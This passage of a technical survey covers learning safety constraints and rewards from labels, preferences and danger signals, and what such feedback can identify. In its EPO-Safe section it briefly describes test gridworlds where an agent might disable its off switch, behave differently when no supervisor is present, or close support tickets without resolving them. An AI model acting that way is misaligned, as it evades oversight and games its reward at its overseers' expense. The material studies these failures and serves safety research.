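Low and colleagues warn that the credits are surrogates useful for control, not estimates of the hidden cost. Suppose the courier crosses three wet cells, each with a true cost of 1, and the recipient refuses the box. Credits of 1, 1 and 0.01 would correspond to learned costs of 0, 0 and 4.6, and would predict the refusal just as well. In the experiments, the learned cost tended to peak around the step where the true total crossed 25, even though earlier violations had contributed equally to that total.

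A safe step can also get a low credit if it appears much more often in refused trajectories than in accepted ones. If the courier passes a dry gate only on its way to deep water, passing the gate predicts refusal as well as entering the water does. A prefix label collected between the gate and the water would show that the gate is safe, because the parcel is still fine at that point. This is one reason frequent labels help. When Low and colleagues labelled prefixes every 40 or 100 steps instead of every 20, the Walker2d agent exceeded the limit and earned less reward, while the Ant agent did slightly better.

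TraCeS doesn't guarantee safety during training either. The agent has to produce some unacceptable trajectories before anyone can label them, and early policies may produce many.

### Combining labels with preferences

TraCeS and RLSF both assume that the reward is known. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) drops this assumption by collecting two kinds of judgement. People compare pairs of trajectory segments by how well the agent does the task, and separately mark each segment safe or unsafe. A segment can be both preferred and unsafe, for example when a car drives quickly through an intersection and nearly hits another car.

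Similar methods for language models train a reward model and a cost model and then optimise a policy against both. Gong and colleagues argue that errors in the two models accumulate over long control tasks. Their method, PRESA, trains the policy directly, much as direct preference optimisation does. It starts from a reference policy π_ref that imitates a fixed dataset, and scores a segment σ by

S(σ) = β Σ γᵗ log(π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)).

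The score is high if training has made the segment's actions more likely. PRESA then uses the policy itself as a classifier, which predicts that a segment is safe with probability

P(safe | σ) = logistic(S(σ) − z),

where z is the average score of the segments in the dataset. Training fits the preferences as closely as possible while requiring the average probability of the correct safety label to be at least δ. A multiplier adjusts the balance between the two aims. PRESA never needs to assign credit to single steps, but it also leaves no separate cost function that designers could inspect or give to another robot. And δ measures how well the policy classifies segments in the dataset, which is different from the share of its own trajectories that will be safe.

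Gong and colleagues evaluated PRESA on a benchmark of 38 simulated tasks, using 10,000 pairs of segments with labels and preferences computed from the true costs and rewards. Of the 17 tasks they report in detail, PRESA exceeded the cost limit on 3, while a version of the two-model approach exceeded it on 12. PRESA's policies often earned less, with an average normalised reward of 0.28 against 0.53 on one group of four tasks. On one task where a robot presses buttons, PRESA stayed within the limit but its reward was slightly negative.

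The PRESA experiments also used human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Human evaluators judged 87% and 83% of PRESA's drives safe, compared with 70% and 55% for the two-model approach. A policy trained on a single overall preference, which mixed safety with task performance, reached 80% and 73%. Asking about safety separately therefore seems to have helped, though the evaluation used only ten trajectories per method across three seeds.

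### Labelling behaviour that has not happened

All these methods need examples of unacceptable behaviour, and for a real robot someone has to let it misbehave or find records of past failures. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose asking people about imagined trajectories instead. Their method is called ReQueST. It first uses recorded behaviour to train a generative model, which can produce new trajectories and estimate how realistic they are. It then searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

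J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here p(τ) is the model's estimate of how likely the trajectory is, J(τ) measures how useful a label would be, and λ sets the balance between them. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn:

- disagreement among several reward models, which finds trajectories they are unsure about;
- high predicted reward, which can expose behaviour that the models wrongly consider good;
- low predicted reward, which produces examples of apparently dangerous behaviour;
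- distance from the trajectories already labelled.

The user labels each transition in the imagined trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe. Labelling every transition, rather than giving one bit per trajectory, avoids the credit assignment problem. The reward model is a classifier with a fixed reward for each category, so it learns the task as well as what to avoid.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left corner of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. During training it started near the goal and rarely came near the trap, but in the final test it started on the far side of the trap. Methods that used labels only from real training trajectories never learned that the trap was unsafe, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly without sending the agent into the trap to collect labels, and its agent never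 got caught in the trap.

This result depended on allowing unrealistic trajectories. With λ = 0, the system could place the agent anywhere in the square, including places no training run could have reached. In a car-racing game with images as input, the most realistic queries worked best, since people would find distorted images hard to judge. Reddy and colleagues used simulated users throughout, so they didn't test how well people can label imagined behaviour.

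Imagining the trajectories also doesn't remove all the danger, because the agent may enter unsafe states while exploring to collect data for the generative model. Reddy and colleagues point out that the same model can serve many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace some of the exploration. The data still limits what the system can ask about. A generative model trained only on images of the courier's dry yard would be unlikely to produce a convincing picture of a puddle.

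## Recovering rules in logic or plain language

A written rule such as "never enter a wet cell" is easier to check than a neural network's weights. A designer can read the rule, realise that it leaves out ice, and add a line without collecting new labels. If a safety classifier gives a harmless dry gate a low score, a designer can't see the mistake by looking at the network's weights.

Researchers have tried to recover such rules from the same kinds of evidence that train neural classifiers and reward models. Some write the rules in formal logic, which has an exact meaning but limits what a rule can express. Others use plain language, which can express almost anything but has to be interpreted.

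### Fitting the numbers in a formula

*Signal temporal logic* describes how measured quantities may change over time. Let w be the depth of water under the courier in millimetres. The rule that the water must always be shallower than some limit c is

G(w < c),

where G means "always". Other operators express "eventually" and "until", so a formula can also require the courier to stay off a road until it has reached the crossing. The *robustness* of a trajectory measures how comfortably it satisfies a formula. Here it is

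ρ = min over t of (c − w_t),

the margin at the worst step. It is positive if the trajectory obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it.

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows the form of the rule but not the numbers in it. They fit the numbers to trajectories labelled safe or unsafe by minimising

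½ × (share of safe trajectories with ρ < 0 + share of unsafe trajectories with ρ > 0).

The system starts with 10 safe and 10 unsafe trajectories and fits the rule's numbers using *Bayesian optimisation*, which chooses the numbers to try next from a statistical model of the results so far. It then trains a policy under the fitted rule, collects labels for 50 of the policy's trajectories and fits the numbers again. It repeats this until 75% of the new trajectories are safe in the task with hazards, or 90% in the other tasks.

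This table shows how well the learned rules classified labelled trajectories and how often policies broke the true rule per episode by the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Unknown numbers | Misclassified | Violations, learned rule | Violations, true rule | Violations, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling between two boundaries | 2 | 2.5% | 8.4 | 1.4 | 390.3 |
| Reaching goals among eight hazards | 16 | 5.3% | 24.3 | 4.9 | 48.8 |
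| Running below a speed limit | 1 | 0% | 0.6 | 1.7 | 957.6 |

A rule can classify every labelled trajectory correctly and still contain the wrong number. The learned speed limit was 3.35 and the true one 3.21, so presumably none of the labelled runs had a top speed between the two. If the courier's safe trips never go through more than 2 mm of water and its unsafe trips all go through at least 5 mm, limits of 3 mm and 4 mm fit equally well. In the task with hazards, the learned position of one hazard was about 0.6 from its true position, which is more than the hazards' radius of 0.4.

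The template already contains much of the rule. For the hazards, it specified their number, shape and size, and left only their coordinates to learn. A designer who forgot about water would be unlikely to write a template with a parameter for its depth. The method is meant for human labellers, but in these experiments a script assigned the labels using the true formula.

### Searching for the whole formula

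*ILCL* learns a constraint as a logical formula from demonstrations and a known reward, without a template. It builds on the game that Kim and colleagues used to learn one constraint from several tasks, but replaces the cost function with the formula.

A genetic algorithm finds the formulas. It starts with simple ones, such as "always x < θ", and creates new candidates by swapping parts between formulas or inserting, replacing and removing operators. For each candidate, it also searches for the best thresholds θ. A candidate scores zero if any demonstration violates it. Otherwise, its score is the share of the learner's trajectories that it rejects, with a penalty for the formula's length. A single mistaken demonstration can therefore eliminate the correct formula, as in Scobee and Sastry's greedy search.

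*ILCL* also converts the formula into a small state machine and adds the machine's current state to the policy's input, so the policy's actions can depend on how much of the rule it has already fulfilled.

In one simulated task, a robot always had to stay away from red regions, and from blue ones until it had reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method found a formula with nearly the same structure and thresholds, such as a minimum distance of 0.205 from red instead of 0.2. Trajectories that obeyed this formula broke the true rule 1.3% of the time. In another task, the robot had to visit red, green and blue in that order. The learned formula, without its thresholds, was

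(eventually blue, until green) until red.

The recovered rule lists the colours in reverse, and it takes some work to see that it requires almost the right order. Trajectories that obeyed it broke the true rule 18.5% of the time, compared with an average of 7.8% over four such examples.

A good formula doesn't guarantee a policy that obeys it. In the hardest transfer test, a simulated gripper had to insert a peg into holes at unfamiliar angles, and 63.3% of its trajectories broke the true rule, many of them only slightly. The researchers attribute this rate to the strict yes-or-no measure and to their training algorithm, which can allow violations when they increase reward. A real robot arm also inserted pegs at three new angles, after four hours of training for each angle.

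The search follows a grammar but not a template. Each basic statement compares one measured quantity, such as the distance to the nearest red region, with a threshold. The researchers supplied these quantities.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) requires less expertise from the user, who labels trajectories and, when able, answers questions in plain language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that is inconsistent with it, so it is practical to start from millions of candidates.

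### Whether people can check a formula

Papers often describe learned formulas as interpretable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on people other than their own authors.

They then tested 62 participants, some with experience in formal methods. Each participant saw 30 sets of rules for a simulated game of capture the flag and had to say whether following the rules would guarantee a win. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

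Participants tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. This is dangerous when someone is checking a robot's rules, because they could confidently approve a bad one. A single speed limit is probably much easier to check than these formulas, which had between 17 and 49 symbols.

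### Compressing preferences into principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse Constitutional AI: they start with judgements about answers and look for a short list of principles, or *constitution*, from which a language model can reconstruct them. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model sees a pair of answers and the one the annotator chose, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
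2. A clustering algorithm groups similar principles.
3. The system keeps one principle from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The system ranks the principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the best few, usually five.

To test a constitution, the researchers give it to a language model and measure how often the model's choices match the original ones.

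| Preferences | Agreement without a constitution | Agreement with one |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 38% | 87% |
| Synthetic: truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
| Synthetic: the same, reversed | 0% | 84% |
| Human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset | 73% | 68% |
| The same human choices, reversed | 27% | 66% |

The synthetic rows use GPT-3.5-Turbo and test each constitution on the 30 pairs that produced it. The AlpacaEval rows use GPT-4o and 65 unseen pairs.

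On ordinary human preferences, the model did slightly better without a constitution because it already shared most of those preferences. The reversed data are a harder test, but they don't show that each principle was correct. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to the model's usual preferences may put it into an "opposite persona" that reverses its other choices too.

The constitutions can reveal biases in the data. On AlpacaEval, three of the six runs produced principles that favoured wordy or redundant answers. However, Findeis and colleagues point out that a principle may fit annotators' choices even if they didn't use it, and that very different constitutions can fit equally well. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) also uses annotators' written reasons for their choices, but still describes this ambiguity as an inherent limitation.

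By default, the algorithm also discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. This removes rules that are too specific to be useful elsewhere, but it could also remove an important safety rule that rarely comes up.

A constitution also doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same constitutions in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list of principles and chose an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons. The language model matched the original choices 64.5% of the time, and the majority vote matched them 60.7% of the time. Some of the language model's accuracy may therefore come from its own preferences rather than the constitution.

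Rewriting vague principles and filtering out weak ones raised the agreement between the two procedures to 78% and almost eliminated the difference in accuracy. Language models still interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they favoured the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated runs of one model.

### Rules from danger warnings

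An agent can also write rules for itself. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, introduces a method called EPO-Safe, in which a language model with fixed weights learns by editing its own instructions. It begins with the single instruction "Navigate to the target efficiently." Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads a description of the environment and its current rules, and writes a complete plan of action. It does this three times per round.
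2. A simulator carries out each plan and records the visible reward. A *danger oracle* adds one bit per step, which says whether the action was dangerous but not why.
3. The model reviews the plans, rewards and warnings, guesses what caused the warnings, and writes up to ten new rules.
4. The new rules replace the old ones. The model keeps no other memory of earlier rounds.

Gallego tested this in five small gridworlds, each with a hidden score that represents what the designer really wants:

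- *Side effects*: a box blocks the shortest path, and pushing it straight down leaves it stuck in a corner.
- *Off switch*: one tile has a 50% chance of freezing the agent, and the agent should not press the button that disables it.
- *Absent supervisor*: stepping on a certain tile always lowers the hidden score, but lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present.
- *Boat race*: the agent should go round a track clockwise.
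- *Whisky and gold*: an item gives 5 points of visible reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random.

The table shows the median hidden score over three random seeds after three rounds. The reward-only agent also rewrites its rules but gets no warnings, and the fixed agent keeps its original instruction.

| Gridworld | Claude Sonnet 4.6: EPO-Safe | Reward only | Fixed | Gemini 3 Flash: EPO-Safe | Reward only | Fixed |
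|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 43 | 35 | 38 | 43 | 35 | 35 |
| Off switch | 42 | 38 | 38 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Absent supervisor | 25 | 17 | 17 | 41 | 41 | 17 |
| Boat race | 20 | −10 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Whisky and gold | 44 | 44 | −4 | 44 | 44 | −4 |

In the side-effects world, EPO-Safe earned 2 points less visible reward than the reward-only agent, but its hidden score was 8 points higher. One of Claude's three runs still ended at 35. In the absent-supervisor world, Claude's median score was 25, with runs ranging from 17 to 41, although the paper's text gives the score as 41. EPO-Safe ended with no warnings in five text-based tasks with similar hazards, such as migrating a database without overwriting data.

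Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone "actively degrades safety". The clearest example is the boat race, where the reward-only agent's hidden score with Claude fell from 20 to 0 to −10 over the three rounds. But its visible reward also fell, from 10 to 0 to −5, so it was not gaining reward at the expense of safety. The reward-only agent also received the message "No safety warnings" after every episode, even dangerous ones, which may have contributed to the decline.

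Elsewhere, reflecting on reward often helped, raising the score in the whisky world from −4 to 44. In the text version of the boat race, where an agent can close support tickets without resolving them, Claude's reward-only agent scored −1, compared with −10 for the fixed agent. Even so, the results show that reward alone is an unreliable way to discover a hidden hazard.

### Coarse and noisy warnings

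The step-by-step warnings largely solve the credit assignment problem that makes trajectory labels hard to use. Gallego also tried feedback for whole episodes in three of the five gridworlds, and the agents reached the same safe behaviour, sometimes a round later. Although the paper describes this feedback as one bit per episode, its prompt template gives the number of warnings, which is more informative.

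In a further experiment, the model received false alarms and was told that warnings might be noisy. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average. Scores in the off-switch and whisky worlds were unaffected, while the score in the absent-supervisor world fell by 59%, from 41 to 17.

In the boat race, a false-alarm rate of only 5% reduced the score from 20 to −10, but the score recovered at higher rates. Gallego suggests that a few false alarms mislead the model, while many prompt it to look for consistent patterns. With so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance. The experiment did not test missed dangers, which Gallego expects to be more harmful because they leave blind spots.

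### Whether the oracle already contains the rules

Gallego argues that recognising danger is easier than explaining it, in reply to the objection that anyone who can build a danger oracle must already know what is dangerous and could write the rules directly. For example, a reviewer might see that pushing a box was a mistake without being able to say how the danger depends on the direction of the push. The oracle also doesn't have to specify what the agent should do instead.

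This reply works well when people provide the warnings, and the same reasoning supports asking people to label trajectories or compare answers. But in these experiments the oracle was a program with access to the hidden score, and in some gridworlds it was hardly simpler than the rule. In the off-switch world, for example, the oracle gives a warning when the agent steps on the button, and the main rule the model learned was to avoid the button. The side-effects world supports the reply better because the oracle only detects a hidden penalty, and the model has to infer which pushes cause it.

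A human reviewer would also have to recognise the danger in time. A box in a corner may look harmless until someone needs to move it. The reviewer doesn't need a complete specification, but the rules can cover only the kinds of danger the reviewer notices.

### Whether the rules are faithful

A rule can be easy to read and still misrepresent the agent. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation is faithful by checking whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

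The rules in EPO-Safe are the only thing that changes between rounds, so they affect what the agent does. But the language model interprets them using its own knowledge of gridworlds and safety, and an observer who sees only the rules doesn't know how much of the agent's behaviour depends on that knowledge.

The rules may also describe the hazard too narrowly. In the side-effects world, the model wrote of the box that "entering from the north is dangerous; entering from the west is safe". Gallego presents this rule as an example of correct safety reasoning. It is correct on that map, but it leaves out the reason for the danger, which is that a box pushed into a corner cannot come out again. On a map with a corner to the east, pushing from the west could trap the box.

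A person could replace the original rule with "never push a box where you cannot move it back", which would work on both maps. Being able to correct a rule this way is an advantage over a neural classifier, but the person has to notice that the original rule is too narrow.

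## What each kind of evidence can determine

Some gaps in what a learner knows can't be filled with more data of the same kind. The courier could make any number of deliveries in a dry yard without learning how bad water is. *Identifiability* is the extent to which unlimited data of one kind would single out the true reward or constraint. We need to describe demonstrations, proxies and comparisons in the same terms before we can compare their identifiability.

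### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues supply such a description, which they call *reward-rational choice*. It has two parts. The *choice set* 𝒞 contains the options the person could have picked, and the *grounding map* ψ turns each option into robot behaviour. The map is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and pressing a button is not a trajectory. The person picks option c with probability

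P(c | r) = exp(β E[R(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β E[R(ψ(c′))]),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in 𝒞.

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding map |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | The trajectory itself |
| Proxy reward | Every proxy the designer could have written | What a robot with that proxy does in the training environment |
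| Shutdown | Press the button, or do nothing | Press: the trajectory so far, then standing still. Do nothing: the trajectory the robot was about to take |

Suppose someone switches the courier off after its first step along route C, just before the first wet cell. Delivering the parcel is worth 10 points, and standing still has no penalty. Switching the courier off gives a return of −1, while letting it continue gives 10 − 4 + 2h, where h is the wet-floor weight. If the person never makes mistakes, h must be below −3.5. If the parcel were worth only 2 points, the same choice would show only that h is below 0.5, so the water could still be harmless.

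The choice set also affects what an instruction means. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still forever. But a person who wanted it to stand still could have told it to do nothing, so a learner that considers the other possible instructions will infer that the robot should still do its job.

### Rewards that produce the same data

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what unlimited data would determine about the reward if people behaved exactly as the learner's model assumes. They treat each kind of evidence as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data that reward would produce. For demonstrations, f(r) is the policy of a demonstrator who has reward r.

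If f(r₁) = f(r₂), a learner cannot distinguish r₁ from r₂, however much of that evidence it has. The *invariance partition* of f puts two rewards in the same class exactly when they produce the same data. A learner can find the class that contains the true reward but cannot tell which member of the class is the true one.

If every reward in the class leads to the same best policy, a learner that only needs a policy can use any of them.

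*Potential shaping* is one way to change a reward without changing the best policy. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, with Φ = 0 where the task ends, and sets

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

As a small check, suppose the courier goes from a depot to a door through either a gate or a lawn. The potentials are 5 for the depot, 3 for the gate, 10 for the lawn and 0 for the door, and γ = 1.

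| Route | True rewards | True return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, gate, door | −1, −1 | −2 | −3, −4 | −7 |
| Depot, lawn, door | −3, −1 | −4 | +2, −11 | −9 |

The courier gains each cell's potential on entering and loses it on leaving, so only the depot's potential remains in the total. Both returns fall by 5, and the return for the gate route is still higher by 2. Yet the shaped reward gives the courier 2 points for stepping onto the grass. A designer who inspected this reward one step at a time could easily conclude that it encourages walking on lawns.

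The other important change alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. Suppose a ramp takes the courier to a dry cell 90% of the time and to a wet cell 10% of the time. The true rewards are −1 and −11, for an average of −2. Rewards of −4 for landing on the dry cell and +16 for landing on the wet one also average −2. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. It doesn't change the expected return of any policy, so it doesn't affect what a rational demonstrator does.

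### What unlimited data would leave open

This table gives their main results for a single environment. A fragment is any piece of a trajectory, and the noisy rows assume Boltzmann-rational people with a known β.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | How much worse each inferior action is, as well as shaping and redistribution |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Shaping, redistribution, and rewards for steps the demonstrator cannot reach |
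| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps the robot cannot reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the reward and rewards for steps that cannot happen, and more in some environments |

An optimal demonstrator's behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. This assumes that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so the learner can treat any action it never sees as inferior. Without this assumption, the all-zero reward fits any behaviour. A learner that sees only trajectories also has no direct evidence about states the demonstrator avoids. Rewards in those states can vary widely, as long as they don't make the states worth visiting.

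A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes takes inferior actions, and an observer can infer how much worse those actions are from how often the demonstrator takes them. However, all these results assume a model of the person that behaviour alone cannot confirm.

In a fixed environment, both kinds of demonstration provide enough information to compute an optimal policy, and so do noisy comparisons. Noiseless comparisons sometimes provide too little information to do so.

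### Why mistakes can be informative

Someone who always prefers the better of two trajectories reveals only their order. Someone who makes Boltzmann-style mistakes also reveals the size of the difference, because close calls produce more mistakes. If p is the share of comparisons in which the person prefers a single step to doing nothing, the reward for that step is

r = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)).

With β = 1, a person with the courier's true reward prefers an ordinary step to nothing 27% of the time, from which the formula gives r = −1. The same formula works for every possible step, so unlimited noisy comparisons of fragments recover all the step rewards exactly.

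In practice, this can take a lot of data. A step into a wet cell has a reward of −11, so the person would prefer it to nothing only about once in 60,000 comparisons. The result also depends on comparing fragments of different lengths. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of equal length, so adding the same number to the reward for every step would change both clips' totals equally, and the comparisons could not reveal it. If that number were positive and large enough, an agent would get more reward by making its task last longer.

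Even noiseless comparisons can fail to determine whether the courier should use the ramp. Suppose people can compare only three outcomes: landing on the dry cell (−1), landing on the wet cell (−11) and taking a dry detour (−3). They rank the dry cell first, the detour second and the wet cell last. The ramp averages −2, so it is better than the detour. If landing on the wet cell were worth −31, the ranking would be the same, but the ramp would average −4 and the detour would be better.

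Longer trajectories may help, since a person could compare the wet cell with detours of many lengths, but how much this reveals depends on which trajectories the environment allows. Another solution is to ask about gambles, such as whether a 10% chance of entering the wet cell is better than the detour. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless choices between probability distributions over complete trajectories determine the reward except for its scale, potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and the rewards for steps the robot cannot reach.

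The advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose a person picks the worse option 5% of the time, however large the difference in reward. The frequencies then contain no information about the size of the difference, but a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 will infer a difference of log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for every pair. If the person ranks A above B and B above C, those two differences add up to about 5.9, but comparing A with C directly gives 2.9 again, so no reward fits all three comparisons.

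Even when mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward between two options grows, the size we infer for that difference depends on how quickly they become rarer. Suppose people choose the better option 88% of the time for one pair and 99.9% for another. Under the Boltzmann model, the second difference is about 3.5 times the first. If the probability follows a cumulative normal curve, it is only 2.6 times as large. We can't trust these sizes without knowing which curve describes people.

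### When the dynamics change

Designers often learn a reward in one environment and use it in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can fail badly even when the two environments differ only slightly. Their theorem covers any evidence that redistribution leaves unchanged, including every kind of demonstration described above. Wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can give that action any expected value in the new one.

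Suppose the ramp wears down, so that the courier now lands on the wet cell half the time. Let x be the learned reward for landing on the dry cell and y the reward for landing on the wet one. The training data require

0.9x + 0.1y = −2.

In the new environment, the ramp's expected reward is L = 0.5x + 0.5y. For any L we like, the values

x = −2.5 − 0.25L and y = 2.5 + 2.25L

satisfy both equations. The true reward has L = −6, but L = +6 fits the training data equally well and would send the courier up the ramp. The general proof is the same. Two different probability distributions always give two independent equations, so a solution always exists.

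Inverse reward design has the same weakness if its candidate rewards are flexible enough. A candidate affects the likelihood only through its expected returns in the training environment, and redistribution doesn't change those. Trajectory comparisons avoid this problem because people see where the robot lands and can judge the dry and wet outcomes separately. But comparisons from the training environment provide no evidence about steps that were impossible there.

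The theorem applies only if the reward can depend on the next state. If it can depend only on the current state and the action, the ramp has a single reward, −2, and there is nothing to redistribute. This restriction removes the ambiguity but can introduce an error. The courier's true penalty depends on where it lands, so when the ramp wears down, its true expected reward falls to −6 while the learned reward stays at −2. Skalse and colleagues say that whether the restriction is warranted depends on the task.

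Shaping can still cause problems under this restriction. If an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, a learner can attach the shaped rewards to actions. In the lawn example, the courier would get +2 for turning towards the lawn at the depot. If a new path leads from that turn straight to the door, the courier will collect the +2 without ever reaching the cell where it would have lost 11.

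### Where trajectory labels fit

Skalse and colleagues don't cover labels that mark whole trajectories acceptable or unacceptable. The following derivation is this reference's own. Suppose a trajectory of T steps is acceptable if its total cost is at most b:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ b.

Multiplying every cost and the limit by the same positive number m changes no labels, because

m(c₁ + … + c_T) ≤ mb

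holds for exactly the same trajectories. If all trajectories have the same length T, adding k to every step's cost and kT to the limit changes no labels either:

(c₁ + k) + … + (c_T + k) ≤ b + kT.

Even unlimited labels therefore cannot determine the scale of the cost or, for trajectories of fixed length, its zero point. The courier's cardboard boxes survive two wet cells but not three. On trips of 20 steps, for example, a cost of 1 per wet cell with a limit of 2 gives the same labels as a cost of 0.5 per dry cell and 1.5 per wet cell with a limit of 12. Under the second rule, a trip with two wet cells costs 12, which is within the limit, and a trip with three costs 13, which is over it.

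For 20-step trips, it makes no difference which rule the learner finds. But on a dry 40-step trip, the total under the second rule is 20, so the learner would reject a safe delivery. Training on trips of different lengths would expose the mistake.

The labels also don't determine the exact limit. If each wet cell costs 1, any limit from 2 up to, but not including, 3 gives the same labels. The choice of limit matters if a designer uses the learned cost in a constrained MDP, which limits the average cost per trip. A policy that averages 2.5 wet cells per trip would violate a limit of 2 but satisfy a limit of 2.9.

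Labels also don't indicate how to rank two acceptable trajectories. A direct dry delivery and one that wanders around the yard for an hour can both be acceptable. With enough labels, a learner might work out that a trip with two wet cells has a higher cost than a dry one, but the rule doesn't favor lower costs below the limit. Any preference between acceptable trajectories has to come from a separate reward.

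Noise could fix the scale here too. If people accept a trajectory with probability logistic(b − C), where C is its total cost, the acceptance rate determines b − C exactly. As with comparisons, this works only if people's mistakes follow that formula.

### Planning for the worst compatible reward

When the data fit many rewards, a planner still has to choose a policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the one that does least badly under the worst reward compatible with the feedback. For planning in a new environment, they measure how badly a policy does by its regret. The planner picks

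π* = argmin_π max_r [best return under r − return of π under r],

where r ranges over the feasible set of rewards that fit the feedback. The regret at the solution tells the designer how much could still go wrong. If it is too high, the feedback is not informative enough for the task, and the designer needs more of it or must accept a weaker guarantee.

This rule differs from the worst-case planning in inverse reward design, which maximises the lowest return. Measuring regret removes the need for a reference point, but it can also make the planner less cautious. Take the courier's deployment yard again, with three candidate weights for wet cells:

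| Route | Regret if −10 | Regret if 0 | Regret if +10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (two wet cells) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| D (dry) | 0 | 4 | 24 | 24 |

A courier that has to pick one route now takes C, through the water, because C's largest regret is 16 points and D's is 24. If it can choose at random, it takes C 60% of the time, which lowers the largest expected regret to 9.6. If the designer can rule out the +10 weight, D's largest regret falls to 4 and the courier takes D, which avoids the water. The result depends heavily on which rewards the designer considers possible.

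The algorithm in this paper, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one given policy is than another. It doesn't plan. In a small simulation with six pieces of feedback, the difference between two policies ranged from −0.62 to 1.02 across the rewards compatible with that feedback. The range includes zero, so the feedback did not determine which policy was better. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary compatible reward could have led to an error of 1.64.

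Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, explain that planning against the worst reward in the feasible set is generally intractable and may produce a policy that is too conservative. The feasible set is also unbounded, so the worst-case regret is infinite unless the designer limits the size of the rewards, and it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces.

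An alternative is to plan with the average reward in a bounded part of the feasible set. Ramachandran and Amir showed that the mean reward minimises expected loss, but the mean depends on the prior. Even a uniform prior over all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some demonstrated policies more likely than others before any data arrive. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors without this bias and derive a formula for the average. As in Bayesian IRL, however, averaging doesn't make a planner cautious.

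Another option is to add an assumption about bad behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes choosing the compatible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest lead over a policy known to be much worse, or over random actions if none is available. This avoids constant rewards, under which every policy does equally well. But like Ng and Russell's margin, this method picks a reward without showing that it is the true one.

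### Choosing the feedback and the environment

A more direct remedy is to collect evidence that rules out more rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each can distinguish rewards that the other cannot. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single one.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, studied both choices for linear rewards and people who never make mistakes. Every preference for trajectory ξ⁺ over ξ⁻ then gives a constraint on the weights:

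w·(φ(ξ⁺) − φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0.

With five queries of each kind in a small gridworld, demonstrations ruled out the most reward weights, because each one compares an optimal trajectory with every alternative from the same start. With unlimited queries, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can also rank two bad trajectories or two that start in different places. Shutdowns ruled out the fewest in both cases.

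This fits an earlier experiment by Jeon and colleagues, in which a learner in simulated gridworlds could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The best strategy was to ask for demonstrations first and then use comparisons to refine the reward. Jeon and colleagues add that if people can choose how to give feedback, their choice is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off instead of correcting its path probably thinks stopping it is better.

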